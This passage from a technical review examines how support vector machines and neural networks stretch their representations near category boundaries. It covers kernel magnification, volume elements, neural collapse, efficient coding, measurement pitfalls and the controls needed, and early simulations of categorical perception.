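A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between them. If no flat surface separates the raw inputs, the machine maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions and separates the classes there. A kernel function K(x, x′) gives the dot product of two mapped points, so the program never has to compute φ. The examples nearest the surface, called support vectors, determine its position.

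Amari and Wu (1999), in *Improving support vector machine classifiers by modifying kernel functions*, worked out how such a map changes sizes. The matrix

g_ij(x) = ∂φ/∂x_i · ∂φ/∂x_j

gives the distance between the mapped points of two inputs a small step apart, whatever the direction of the step. The square root of its determinant, √det g, is the factor by which the map enlarges a small region around x. Amari and Wu called it the magnification factor. For the widely used Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), it is the same everywhere, so the map gives the boundary no special treatment.

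Their method adds that treatment by hand. They train the machine once to find the support vectors, multiply the kernel by c(x)c(x′), where c is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps of width τ centred on the support vectors, and train the machine again. In one test, they drew 100 random points from a square that a sine curve divided into two classes. The original machine misclassified 8.0 per cent of the square. With τ = 0.25, the modified machine misclassified 4.2 per cent and used 17 support vectors instead of 24. The error stayed above 7 per cent with narrower bumps (τ = 0.1), which magnified isolated spots, and with wider ones (τ = 0.5), which magnified almost everything.

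That result comes from one random sample of 100 points, though the failure of the other two settings suggests that the location of the magnification matters. On medical records of breast tumours, the best setting reduced the errors from 9 to 7 in 200 cases, which could easily be due to chance. Williams, Li and colleagues later modified the method to make it less fragile in *A geometric method to improve the performance of the support vector machine*.

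Amari and Wu want high resolution at the boundary and lower resolution elsewhere, as the theory of optimal classification predicts, but for a different reason. The mapped points in a support vector machine have no noise. The machine measures its margin in the mapped space, so magnifying one region changes which boundary it chooses from a limited number of examples. Stretching could therefore help a noiseless classifier, which doesn't follow from the argument based on noise.

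### Magnification that ordinary training produces

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, asked whether neural networks learn this magnification without being designed to. (The paper was published in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*) They took a hidden layer as the map φ and computed √det g, which they call the volume element, at different stages of training. They studied hidden layers because magnification near the boundary is almost inevitable at the output, where the probabilities must change for the network to classify correctly.

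If the stimulus varies along one dimension and every unit has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the volume element √det g equals σ√F_code. The volume element can also be computed for a layer without noise, where F_code is infinite. With many input dimensions, it is the product of the stretches in all directions, so doubling a region in one direction and halving it in another leaves the volume element unchanged.

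Their baseline is a very wide layer with random weights. They proved that its volume element depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so before training it has no relation to the categories. But for one common kind of S-shaped unit, the volume element is highest at the origin and falls in every direction. This adds to the doubt about whether training produced the whole peak in the one-dimensional 2022 simulation, where the boundary was at the origin.

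In one experiment, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks on 400 points spread uniformly over a square, again with a sine curve as the boundary. At first the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the curve. By the end they lay near it, following it closely in a layer of 250 units but only roughly in a layer of 5. Since the points were equally dense everywhere, the frequency of the stimuli cannot explain where the peaks formed. The categories also didn't overlap, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's derivation doesn't cover this task. In a network with three hidden layers, all three magnified the region near the boundary, and the contrast grew with depth.

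They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units to classify handwritten digits, and tested it on blends of two digits, made by averaging the pixels in varying proportions. After training, the volume element was largest near the middle of the path from one digit to the other, roughly where the network's answer changed. A 34-layer image classifier that reached 92 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs gave a similar but less tidy result.

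The middle of such a path is close to a boundary, but it is also far from any training image, because averaging pixels does not produce realistic images. Two further tests help to separate these explanations. When the researchers blended three correctly classified images of frogs, the volume element had no clear peak. When they blended three planes and the network mistook part of the region for a ship, the volume element rose near the mistaken boundary. The stretch therefore follows the network's decisions, even where they are wrong. The researchers also found larger volume elements for ambiguous digits from an image generator than for clean digits, but they say that this needs more rigorous study.

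"Magnify" is a relative term here. In the photograph classifier, the volume element at ordinary test images fell during training, so some of the contrast came from compression around clear examples. The number of dimensions also makes the peaks hard to interpret. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if a small step in any direction produced a change 1 per cent larger at one image than at another, the volume element at the first would be about 2,400 times as large. A high peak could therefore come from a strong stretch across the boundary or from slight stretches in hundreds of directions unrelated to it.

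In one exception to the main result, the task had just four points, at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same category. Widening the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units made the network learn the task faster, but it also made the volume element more symmetrical around the origin and less related to the boundaries. Networks can evidently learn categories without magnifying the boundary between them. One reason is that in some very wide networks each unit barely changes during training, so the hidden layer nearly keeps its random initial geometry and the learning happens in the read-out. Width alone doesn't determine whether a network magnifies the boundary, since the 250-unit layer in the sine-curve task did develop a clear peak.

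Boundary magnification can also appear in networks trained without category labels. Barlow Twins trains a network to give similar activity patterns to two distorted versions of the same image. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network this way, then fitted a simple classifier to its representation. The volume element was largest near that classifier's boundaries. It showed no clear pattern with SimCLR, another label-free method, perhaps because SimCLR rescales every activity pattern to the same length.

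The Barlow Twins result makes it harder to attribute a stretch to category learning. If images of frogs and horses form separate clusters, that clustering alone may lead a network to stretch the space between them. *The Influence of Categories on Perception* (Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan, 2009) cites an experiment with a similar result in people. Participants became better at telling apart stimuli from two distinct clusters even when both clusters had the same label.

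### Compression late in training

A classifier can go on learning after it has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, because raising the probability of the correct category from 0.99 to 0.999 still cuts the penalty from 0.010 to 0.001. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that the last hidden layer approaches a regular arrangement during this late stage, which they called neural collapse. The activity patterns of all the training examples in a class converge on their mean, so variation within the class almost disappears. The class means move as far apart as they can while staying equally distant from one another. Measured from their common centre, two means point in opposite directions, three lie 120 degrees apart and ten lie about 96 degrees apart. The read-out weights line up with these means.

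Collapse is a matter of degree, and according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), its properties begin to appear before the network stops making errors on its training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists several conditions it depends on, including the surplus of adjustable weights, the training penalty and the optimisation method.

Collapse predicts extreme compression within categories and large distances between them. Its prediction for the boundary depends on the training set. If the training examples of two categories fill a continuum up to the boundary and all collapse to their category means, the whole distance between the means must fall between the two examples on either side of the boundary. If the training set contains only clear cats and clear dogs, collapse doesn't determine how the network represents the morphs between them. The activity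 could jump at the midpoint, jump close to the dog or change by the same amount at every step.

Collapse on the training examples does not always carry over to new ones either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not in an 18-layer image classifier, and describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set accompanied worse performance on new data. A researcher who measures compression on training images may therefore find much more of it than on new images.

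When categories overlap, neural collapse and optimal classification lead to different representations. Suppose two nearly identical stimuli lie close to the boundary, and the training set labels one a cat and the other a dog. A network that has memorised and collapsed both examples maps each to the mean of its labelled category. A network at the optimum described by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal gives them nearly the same activity pattern, with a probability near one half for each category. Neural collapse is consistent with the optimal account, and helps explain compression, for clear examples, but it conflicts with that account for ambiguous ones.

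### Coding the stimuli instead of the categories

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory systems transmit as much information about a stimulus as their limited resources allow, whatever its category. In *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012), Ganguli and Simoncelli analysed how the frequency of each stimulus value affects the best allocation of neurons and of the electrical pulses they signal with. They developed the idea into a testable theory of noisy neural populations in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (2014).

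A common version of the theory, which Wei and Stocker also adopted, is easy to derive. An observer can just tell two stimuli apart, with a d′ of 1, when they differ by 1/√F_code. The number of such steps along a whole continuum is therefore ∫√F_code(x) dx. Suppose that the layer has a fixed number of them to distribute. If its activity pins the stimulus down closely, its information about x is ½∫p(x) ln F_code(x) dx plus a constant, where p(x) is how often each value occurs. This is largest when

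√F_code(x) ∝ p(x).

Resolution should thus be in proportion to frequency, so that each distinguishable step covers the same share of the stimuli.

If two equally common Gaussian categories are centred at −1 and 1, each with variance 0.25, stimuli are about 3.7 times as frequent at either centre as at the boundary. Resolution should therefore be about 3.7 times as high at the centres, which is the opposite of categorical perception. If the same layer, under the same limit, were optimised to lose as little information as possible about the category, its resolution, √F_code, would instead be proportional to the cube root of p × F_cat and about 5.9 times as high at the boundary as at the centres.

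The contrast depends on how far apart the categories are. The table gives the resolution at the boundary divided by the resolution at x = 1, under the same limit in every case.

| Category centres (variance 0.25) | Layer codes the stimuli | Layer codes the categories |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.27 | 5.9 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In the second row, the categories overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single hump, highest at the boundary, so both theories predict a peak there. The one-dimensional simulation of 2022 used these categories, so its peak is not evidence that the layer was coding categories rather than favouring common stimuli. The two-dimensional simulation is a better test because its categories were further apart, which made stimuli about 28 per cent less dense at the boundary than at the category centres. Training still made the layer most precise near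 the boundary.

Real classifiers probably resemble the first row more than the second. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (Schneider, 2023) found that the boundaries of trained image networks lie where training data are sparse. Efficient coding of the stimuli would give those regions poor resolution.

The two theories use much of the same mathematics but predict high resolution in different places. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal stress that their derivation concerns identifying categories, not encoding the stimuli efficiently. When a network is trained only with category labels, the penalty does not directly reward accurate coding of the stimulus, so the classification theory is the more plausible explanation. Networks that learn to reconstruct or predict their own input are rewarded for accurate coding, so stimulus frequency is a serious alternative explanation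 of any uneven spacing in their representations.

### Warped judgements from an even encoding

Unlike the accounts so far, which place the warping in the encoding, Feldman and colleagues place it in the interpretation. They wanted to explain the perceptual magnet effect, in which listeners find it harder to tell sounds apart near a typical example of a vowel. Six-month-old infants show a related pattern. They treat nearby sounds as equivalent to an /i/ more readily when that /i/ is typical.

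On their account, a listener tries to recover the sound the speaker intended. She hears only a version altered by articulation, acoustics and her own hearing, but she knows which sounds the language tends to use. Her best guess combines what she heard with this knowledge, so it lies closer to a category centre than the sound she heard. She wants more than the name of the vowel, because the finer detail carries information about neighbouring sounds and the speaker.

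A small calculation gives the size of the effect. Let the intended sounds come from the two categories at −1 and 1, with variance 0.25, and let the noise also have variance 0.25. If the listener hears the value S, her best estimate of the intended sound is

½S + ½[P(right|S) − P(left|S)],

where the probabilities are those of the right-hand and left-hand categories. Two heard sounds 0.1 apart give estimates 0.15 apart at the boundary but only 0.057 apart at a category centre, a ratio of 2.6. The noise is the same everywhere, so nothing in the encoding is uneven. With a quarter of the noise variance the ratio falls to 1.8, and with no noise the estimates equal the sounds. Feldman and colleagues tested listeners on the link between noise and warping, and report that the results support it.

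Warping the estimates does not by itself improve discrimination. The rule that spreads the estimates apart near the boundary spreads the noise by the same factor, so a listener deciding which of two sounds lies further to the right does no better with the estimates than with the sounds themselves. A peak in discrimination requires something more, such as extra noise after the estimate, or a listener who calls two sounds different only when their estimates differ by more than some fixed amount. This fits the results of Schouten and colleagues fairly well, since their peak appeared only in the task that biased listeners more.

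Applied to a network, the account predicts even spacing in the layers that encode the stimulus and warped spacing where the network forms its estimate. The competing idea, that learning categories reshapes the encoding, also predicts that judgements will be compressed inside categories and expanded at the boundary. The two are hard to distinguish in a deep network because any layer can compute an estimate from the layer before it. A warped late layer may be the estimate, computed from evenly spaced activity in earlier layers. The account also applies more naturally to a network trained to clean up noisy input than to one trained only to name categories, which does not need to recover the detail of the original sound.

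### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct test of efficient coding would be to change the labels and keep the stimuli the same. A researcher could train two networks on the same uniformly distributed continuum, placing the category boundary a third of the way along for one and two thirds for the other. Each network should stretch the continuum at its own boundary if the networks code the categories, but neither should have a peak if they code the stimuli. Because both networks start from the same random weights, comparing them also removes any peak that comes from the shape of the units. Goldstone's experiment with squares used the same logic in people.

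Varying the noise might distinguish the remaining accounts, which moving the boundary cannot do because all of them tie the warping to the categories. If the stretch protects a layer against its own noise, training with noisy hidden units should strengthen it, and training without that noise should weaken or abolish it. A stretch appeared in the networks of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues even though the training recipes they describe add no noise to the hidden units, which is some evidence against noise as the only cause. Under the Bayesian account, the relevant noise is in the stimulus, and increasing it should strengthen the warping of the estimates without changing the spacing in the earliest layers.

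Optimal classification predicts that a representation stretches across the category boundary but not along it. The volume element does not distinguish between these directions. Measuring the stretch in each direction separately would show whether the high peaks for image classifiers come from the direction that changes the category or from the many that don't.

To test whether neural collapse sharpens a category boundary, a researcher could include pairs of almost identical, ambiguous stimuli with opposite labels in the training set and measure the distance between their activity patterns as training continues. If the patterns stay close together, the layer is tracking the probability of each category. If they move towards opposite class means after the network has memorised the labels, memorisation explains at least part of the sharpness of a boundary measured late in training.

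## How warping is measured in a network, and the controls it needs

All these tests require a measure of how far apart a layer places neighbouring stimuli. Because F_code is infinite for a noiseless layer, researchers either assume some noise or measure the distance between activity patterns directly. Either choice can create a peak at a category boundary or hide one.

### Fisher information with assumed noise

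For a noiseless layer, the simplest assumption is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² on every unit. F_code is then ‖f′(x)‖²/σ², where f(x) is the layer's activity pattern, f′(x) is its rate of change with x, and ‖f′(x)‖² is the sum of the units' squared rates of change. The choice of σ scales the whole curve of F_code against x, so it doesn't affect where the curve peaks or how high the peak is relative to the rest.

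The assumed type of noise can affect both. In the formula for weak noise that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive in the 2025 paper, F_code is the sum over units of each unit's squared slope divided by the variance of its noise. Suppose a layer has two sigmoid units, one rising from 0 to 1 along a continuum and the other falling from 1 to 0, both at one half at the midpoint. F_code peaks at the midpoint if the noise is equal on both units, or if its variance is proportional to the unit's activity. But if the standard deviation is proportional to the activity, as in one common form of dropout, F_code is lowest at the midpoint, about half its value at the ends. This is because a nearly silent unit then has almost no noise, so even tiny changes in its activity are detectable.

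A real layer has many units with different thresholds, so the contrast would rarely be so stark. But an F_code curve for a noiseless network still depends partly on the researcher's assumption. When noise is correlated, the units' contributions no longer simply add up, so F_code is hard to calculate and any substitute is hard to check against it. In their workshop paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal list estimating F_code under these conditions as an open problem.

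### Distances between activity patterns

The usual substitute is the cosine distance between the patterns of two neighbouring stimuli:

D(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖).

This measure depends only on the angle between the activity patterns. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose it for their 2022 experiments because it allows comparisons between layers with different numbers of units, and they suggest that others try measures that include the strength of the activity. In a 2025 test on handwritten digits, its curve closely matched that of F_code.

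Cosine distance ignores the strength of a layer's response, so it can miss important differences. If a layer has two units and its pattern moves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the cosine distance is 0. If it moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the cosine distance is about 0.005. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is 0.1 in both cases. A layer might respond to increasingly clear pictures of a dog by activating its units more strongly but in the same proportions. Cosine distance would then show complete compression within the category, even though the layer still distinguished the pictures.

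Cosine distance can also create a peak. Suppose the pattern moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten equal steps. Every step has a Euclidean length of 0.14, but the cosine distance is 0.006 for the first and last steps and 0.019 for the two in the middle. The line is closest to the origin at its midpoint, so a step of the same length there turns the pattern through a larger angle. Training often makes two categories activate different units, which widens the angle between the ends of the continuum. Training could therefore produce a middle peak in cosine distance even if the Euclidean steps stayed equal.

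For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so if a layer's representation turns twice as fast at the boundary, its peak is four times as high. Under equal noise, F_code also grows with the square of the Euclidean step, while the discriminability d′ grows in proportion to the step. A fourfold peak in cosine distance or F_code therefore corresponds to only about a twofold gain in discriminability. Cosine distances also can't be added along a continuum. The distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.29, and so is the distance from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1.

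Euclidean distance avoids these problems but depends on the overall size of the activity. If training doubles every activity in a layer, all the distances double even though nothing has been warped. Dividing each step by the average step in the same layer corrects for this. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly divides the step across the boundary by the mean of the other steps, so a ratio of 1 means no stretch. But the ratio cannot distinguish expansion across the boundary from compression within the categories. If five steps of length 1 become 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 after training, or 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, the ratio is 2 either way. Telling them apart requires comparing the lengths before and after training, with some correction for overall growth.

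### Scores for a whole layer

A continuum tests one path between two stimuli. To describe a whole layer, researchers usually take ordinary examples, such as the test images, and compare distances within categories with distances between categories.

The categoricality index of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible distance d, one finds the share of within-category pairs that are no further apart than d, and the same share for between-category pairs. The index is the largest difference between the two shares. It is 0 if the two sets of distances have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, use a simpler clustering index based on averages:

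(between − within) / (between + within).

Suppose that one layer has within-category distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and between-category distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Another layer has within-category distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and between-category distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6 in both layers, so both have a clustering index of 0.33. The categoricality index is 1 for the first layer, where every between-category distance exceeds every within-category distance, and 0.67 for the second, where they overlap. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal prefer their categoricality index because it distinguishes such cases. Its weakness is that it can't register further separation once it reaches 1. If the first layer's between-category distances grew tenfold, the clustering index would rise to 0.90 and the categoricality index would not change.

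In practice, both indices are usually positive even without learning. Images of the same digit resemble one another before any processing, so even a copy of the pixels will usually have a positive score. Chance also raises the categoricality index a little. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used 1,000 pairs of each kind for their digit networks, and random samples of that size give an average of about 0.04 even when the two distributions are identical. The difference between a trained and an untrained network is therefore more informative than either score alone.

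### Decoding, clustering and stretching

These scores do not measure warping. Categories can be decoded from a layer, and its activity patterns can cluster by category, even if the layer does not stretch the space between stimuli at the boundary.

The simplest case is a layer that copies its input, f(x) = x. If x runs from 0 to 1 and the categories meet at 0.5, thresholding the activity at 0.5 decodes the category perfectly. Each step in the layer's activity is as long as the corresponding step in the stimulus, so there is no warping. The table compares this layer with two others, using Euclidean distance and test steps of 0.02.

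| Layer and stimuli | Decoding | Clustering index | Categoricality index | Boundary step relative to other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies stimuli spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Perfect | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Same stimuli, with an extra gap of 0.1 at the boundary | Perfect | 0.57 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Copies stimuli that fall only between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1 | Perfect | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1 |

The unwarped copy in the first row has substantial scores because stimuli in the same half of a line tend to be closer together. Making the boundary step six times as long adds only 0.07 to the clustering index. The third layer has the highest scores but no stretch, because the stimuli had formed two clusters before they reached it. A rising index from layer to layer is good evidence that a network increasingly groups inputs by category, but a researcher has to measure steps along a continuum to show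 that the network stretches the boundary.

Decoding is even weaker evidence. A linear decoder has one adjustable weight per unit, so when units far outnumber stimuli, it can usually separate the stimuli into any two groups the researcher chooses. Cacioli uses 17 numbers to decode whether a number has one digit or more, in layers with thousands of units. Perfect accuracy on those 17 numbers is very little evidence of how the layers arrange them.

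### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis uses all the distances in a layer at once. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, a researcher makes a square table with one row and one column for each stimulus, and enters the dissimilarity between the activity patterns of each pair. The researcher then correlates this table with another from a second network, a brain region or a theory. The main advantage, according to *Representational geometry*, is that the researcher doesn't have to match individual units in one system to units in the other.

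One can test for warping by comparing the layer's table of distances with two predicted tables, one continuous and one that adds extra distance to pairs that cross the boundary. For numbers, Cacioli's continuous prediction is the difference between their logarithms, and the alternative adds 1 to every pair with different numbers of digits. The comparison uses a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. In the set of numbers from 4 to 20, the largest logarithmic difference within a category is 0.81, between 4 and 9, so adding 1 puts every between-category pair, even 9 and 10, above every within-category pair. If the layer fits the second table better, its categories are further apart than the continuous prediction allows, but the fit doesn't show how large the extra distance at the boundary is.

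Regression estimates that size by predicting each distance from the continuous difference, then adding a term for crossing the boundary and measuring how much more of the variation it explains. Seventeen stimuli produce 136 distances, but each stimulus appears in 16 of them, so a standard significance test that treats the distances as independent will overstate the certainty. Permutation tests account for this dependence by randomly reassigning the stimuli to the rows and columns of the distance table. If the continuous prediction has the wrong shape, the boundary term may also absorb part of the error, since pairs that cross the boundary are further apart on average. Repeating the analysis with a false boundary in a nearby range, as Cacioli does at 15, gives an idea of how large that error is.

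*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* also reports a "category clustering index", but defines it as the share of the variation in a distance table explained by a model made of category clusters, so its values are not comparable with those of Mehrer and colleagues.

### Uneven steps and morphing tools

Even a well-chosen distance will peak at the boundary if the stimuli change fastest there. In one of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's series of cat and dog pictures, neighbouring images differed most where a tongue appeared, and the distance in the early layers also peaked there. The researchers could tell that this peak came from the images because they had measured the distances between the input images too.

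Morphing tools make this problem more likely. Averaged pixels look unrealistic, so researchers often use a second network, called a generator, that turns a short list of numbers, or code, into a realistic image. They move the code in equal steps from one image to the other. Equal steps in the code need not produce equal changes in the image, and there is reason to expect the largest changes midway. Suppose a generator turns codes drawn from a Gaussian distribution into images with the same distribution as its training data. If the training data contain many clear cats, many clear dogs and little in between, the image must change quickly as the code moves between cat and dog, or the generator would produce too many ambiguous animals.

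For example, a generator could exactly reproduce the two categories from the previous section, centred at −1 and 1 with variance 0.25, while keeping the codes in order. Equal steps in the code would then change the stimulus about 4.6 times as much at the midpoint as at a category centre, and a layer that only copied the stimulus would have a 4.6-fold peak in Euclidean distance. An autoencoder learns to compress images into codes and reconstruct them. Its codes don't have to follow a Gaussian distribution, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that equal steps in the code change the image equally either.

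Comparing two networks on the same images corrects for uneven steps between images better than generating extra images and selecting those that are equally far apart. Selection requires a measure of distance between images, and pixel distance is a poor one, because shifting a striped cat slightly to the left changes many pixels but hardly changes what the image shows. If the change in the image per step doubles at some point, F_code becomes four times as large there in every network, so dividing one network's F_code by the other's removes the unevenness. The choice of the second network determines what else the comparison removes.

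Averaging over many continua can introduce a subtler error. Networks put the boundary in different places on different continua, so in one of their digit experiments Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal shifted each curve to line up the points where the two categories were equally likely. But the output is more likely to cross that point during a large change in the image than during a small one. If half the steps had length 1 and half had length 3, and the output changed in proportion to the image, the crossing would fall in a long step three times out of four. The average step at the crossing would then be 2.5, compared with 2 overall, which would produce a 25 per cent peak without any warping. Lining up the input distances at the same points would reveal this error.

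### Comparisons that isolate category learning

A continuum from one dog to another tests whether the middle of any morph is stretched. Generated images may look least natural halfway between two real ones, and a network might respond strongly to that whether or not the category changes. If the stretching peaks between a dog and a cat but not between two dogs, unnatural images cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is fair only if the two dogs differ about as much as the dog and the cat, and they often don't, because animals of the same species tend to look more alike.

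An untrained control uses the same stimuli and network structure but has random weights. It reveals any peak that comes from the images, the shape of the units or the way the network receives its input. Ideally it is the same network, saved before training began. A base language model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, does not qualify because it has already been trained to predict an enormous amount of text.

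An untrained control cannot show which part of the training mattered. A network that learns to recognise animals also learns to detect fur, eyes and tongues, and becomes more sensitive wherever one of these appears in a morph. Learning without labels can have the same effect, as it did in the Barlow Twins network. If a peak is absent before training and present afterwards, some kind of learning produced it, but the categories may have contributed little.

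Moving the boundary is the strongest test of acquired warping because the two networks being compared differ only in their labels. It can also separate coding of the categories from coding of the stimuli. Suppose a continuum has five steps whose lengths in the input are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1. Network A has its boundary in the second step and network B in the fourth, and learning doubles the length of the step that contains the boundary.

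| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A divided by B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both networks have their longest step in the middle, where neither has a boundary, so looking at either one alone would suggest that its boundary had no effect. Dividing A's step lengths by B's removes the effect of the uneven input and leaves a peak at A's boundary and a dip at B's. It would also cancel whatever the two networks learned from the images regardless of the labels, which a comparison with an untrained network cannot do.

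The test is hard to apply to real categories, because a boundary moved into the middle of the dog category may not follow any visible feature, and the network may have to memorise images to learn it. Retraining a large language model for this test would also be very expensive. If the peak moves with the labels, the labels caused it, but the test doesn't show why.

The choice of network and layer also matters. A peak in the output layer is almost inevitable, so earlier layers are a more interesting test, but these layers differ from network to network. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent accuracy. In the final layer they analysed, the distance tables of two networks shared on average only 44 per cent of their variation. The average positions of the categories agreed much better,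 at 88 per cent, so most of the disagreement was in the arrangement of individual images.

A continuum between two particular images depends on that arrangement, so a single curve from one network is poor evidence, even if it is smooth. The layers that separated the categories best were also the least consistent across networks, so repetition matters most in the late layers, where the effect is usually largest. For the moved-boundary comparison, researchers should give both networks in a pair the same starting weights and repeat the comparison with many pairs.

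None of these comparisons shows that a network uses the warped representation. A researcher can test this by intervening on the network's activity. Cacioli finds the direction in a layer that best separates the two categories, adds activity in that direction and records how the model's answer changes, with equally strong additions in random directions as a control. A larger effect for the category direction shows that later layers are sensitive to it. But the intervention doesn't change the spacing of stimuli along that direction, so it can't show whether the stretch is useful. Testing that would require evening out the spacing, adding noise and checking whether the network classifies ambiguous stimuli less accurately.

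### Geometry or behaviour?

Researchers disagree about whether a network must also identify and discriminate stimuli, as people do in the classic experiments.

Cacioli argues that geometry alone can show that a network has categorical structure. On this view, psychologists rely on identification and discrimination tasks because they cannot observe a person's representations directly. Researchers can observe a network's representations, so a stretch at the category boundary is itself evidence, and the two behavioural tasks are sufficient but not necessary. Most of the language models in Cacioli's study had such a stretch between one-digit and two-digit numbers but could not reliably identify which numbers had one digit. A behavioural definition would exclude these models, as well as a network that learned without labels and has no output for naming categories.

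The opposing argument is that categorical perception is an ability, and a distance between two lists of numbers amounts to an ability only when some later process can use it. Cacioli attributes to McMurray a strict behavioural standard, under which people must discriminate better than their identification predicts, so that silent labelling alone cannot explain the result. Applying that test requires a system that can identify the categories.

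In a noiseless network, the third stimulus of an ABX trial evokes exactly the same pattern as the stimulus it matches. As long as the layer gives A and B different patterns, a program that chooses the nearer pattern will always be right, both within and between categories, so there will be no discrimination peak however strongly the layer is warped. To obtain a peak, the researcher must add noise or limit the precision of the comparison. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, d′ is the Euclidean distance between the patterns for A and B divided by σ, and the geometry predicts discrimination directly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the assumed noise is reasonable.

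The strong definition is nearly useless for hidden layers, because a layer meets it only if it discards every within-category difference that the output probabilities do not reflect. The output layer does this by construction. The weak definition suits hidden layers better.

Distances can establish categorical warping without any behavioural evidence, as the geometric view holds. Calling the result categorical perception also requires at least a stated source of noise and a process that discriminates better because of the stretch. Identification shows where the network's own boundary lies. Without it, the researcher has to choose the boundary, and any abrupt change in the input can look like a learned category.

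## Simulations with small networks

In a small network, the experimenter can choose the stimuli, the labels and the baseline, so the effects of learning the categories should be fairly easy to identify. Researchers have built such networks since 1977. Many reproduced the steep identification curve and the discrimination peak found in human experiments, but the causes differed and did not always include category learning.

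### Categorical behaviour without category training

In 1977, James Anderson and colleagues described a network called the brain-state-in-a-box. Its eight units feed back onto one another, and each unit's activity grows until it hits a fixed limit, so the network settles in a corner of an eight-dimensional box. They stored two patterns in the connections, then tested the network on 16 patterns ranging in equal steps from one stored pattern to the other, with random noise added.

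Identification switched at the midpoint, and discrimination also peaked there when noise was moderate. But the model counted two stimuli as different only if they settled in different corners, and otherwise it guessed. The Haskins formula likewise assumes that listeners discriminate by comparing labels, so the peak comes from the decision rule. The network had also learned only the two end patterns, and it divided the stimuli between them because its feedback pulled each stimulus towards the more similar one.

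TRACE, McClelland and Elman's 1986 model of speech perception, produced a steep curve with connections set by hand. Early in processing, the activity of the two phoneme units changed gradually along an 11-step continuum from g to k. After 60 cycles, the change along the continuum was abrupt, because the two units inhibited each other.

Simulations with synthetic speech show how much the input can contribute to where category boundaries fall. By 2000, researchers had trained small networks on syllables that differed in voice onset time and had first been processed by a computer model of the ear. Each network had two hidden units and was trained only on the two ends of one continuum, at 0 and 80 milliseconds. The networks' boundaries fell at about 21 milliseconds for /ba/–/pa/, 33 for /da/–/ta/ and 42 for /ga/–/ka/. Chinchillas' boundaries had fallen at about 23, 33 and 43, and people's at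 27, 35 and 42.

The training did not specify where the boundaries lay, and networks without hidden units also behaved categorically. When a support vector machine received an ordinary frequency analysis of the sounds instead of the simulated ear's output, the boundary no longer shifted correctly from one pair of consonants to the next. The labels caused the networks to divide each continuum, but the sounds and the simulated ear largely determined where.

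### Distances before and after category training

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, examined a network's hidden representations of eight "lines" of different lengths. A network with 8 inputs and between 2 and 12 hidden units first learned to reproduce its input as its output (auto-association). They then measured the Euclidean distance between the hidden activity patterns for every pair of lines. They measured these distances again after the network had also learned to call lines 1 to 4 "short" and lines 5 to 8 "long" while still reproducing the lines.

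They presented the lines in six codes. In the place code, line 4 is 00010000, with a single active input. In the thermometer code it is 11110000, so longer lines activate more inputs. The other four codes blurred activity into neighbouring inputs or suppressed the neighbours. For each code, they trained 50 networks on auto-association and used each one to start 10 category-learning networks. With all six codes, distances within categories generally shrank and distances between them grew.

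The effect remained with 12 hidden units, so it did not depend on squeezing the lines through a narrow layer. It was already present, though smaller, when a network had only just separated the categories. But it was much weaker in a comparison between auto-association networks and a separate set of networks that had learned both tasks, and some codes did not show it at all. Part of the original effect may therefore depend on comparing each network with its own earlier state. A useful extra control would have been a network that continued auto-association for as long as the others learned categories.

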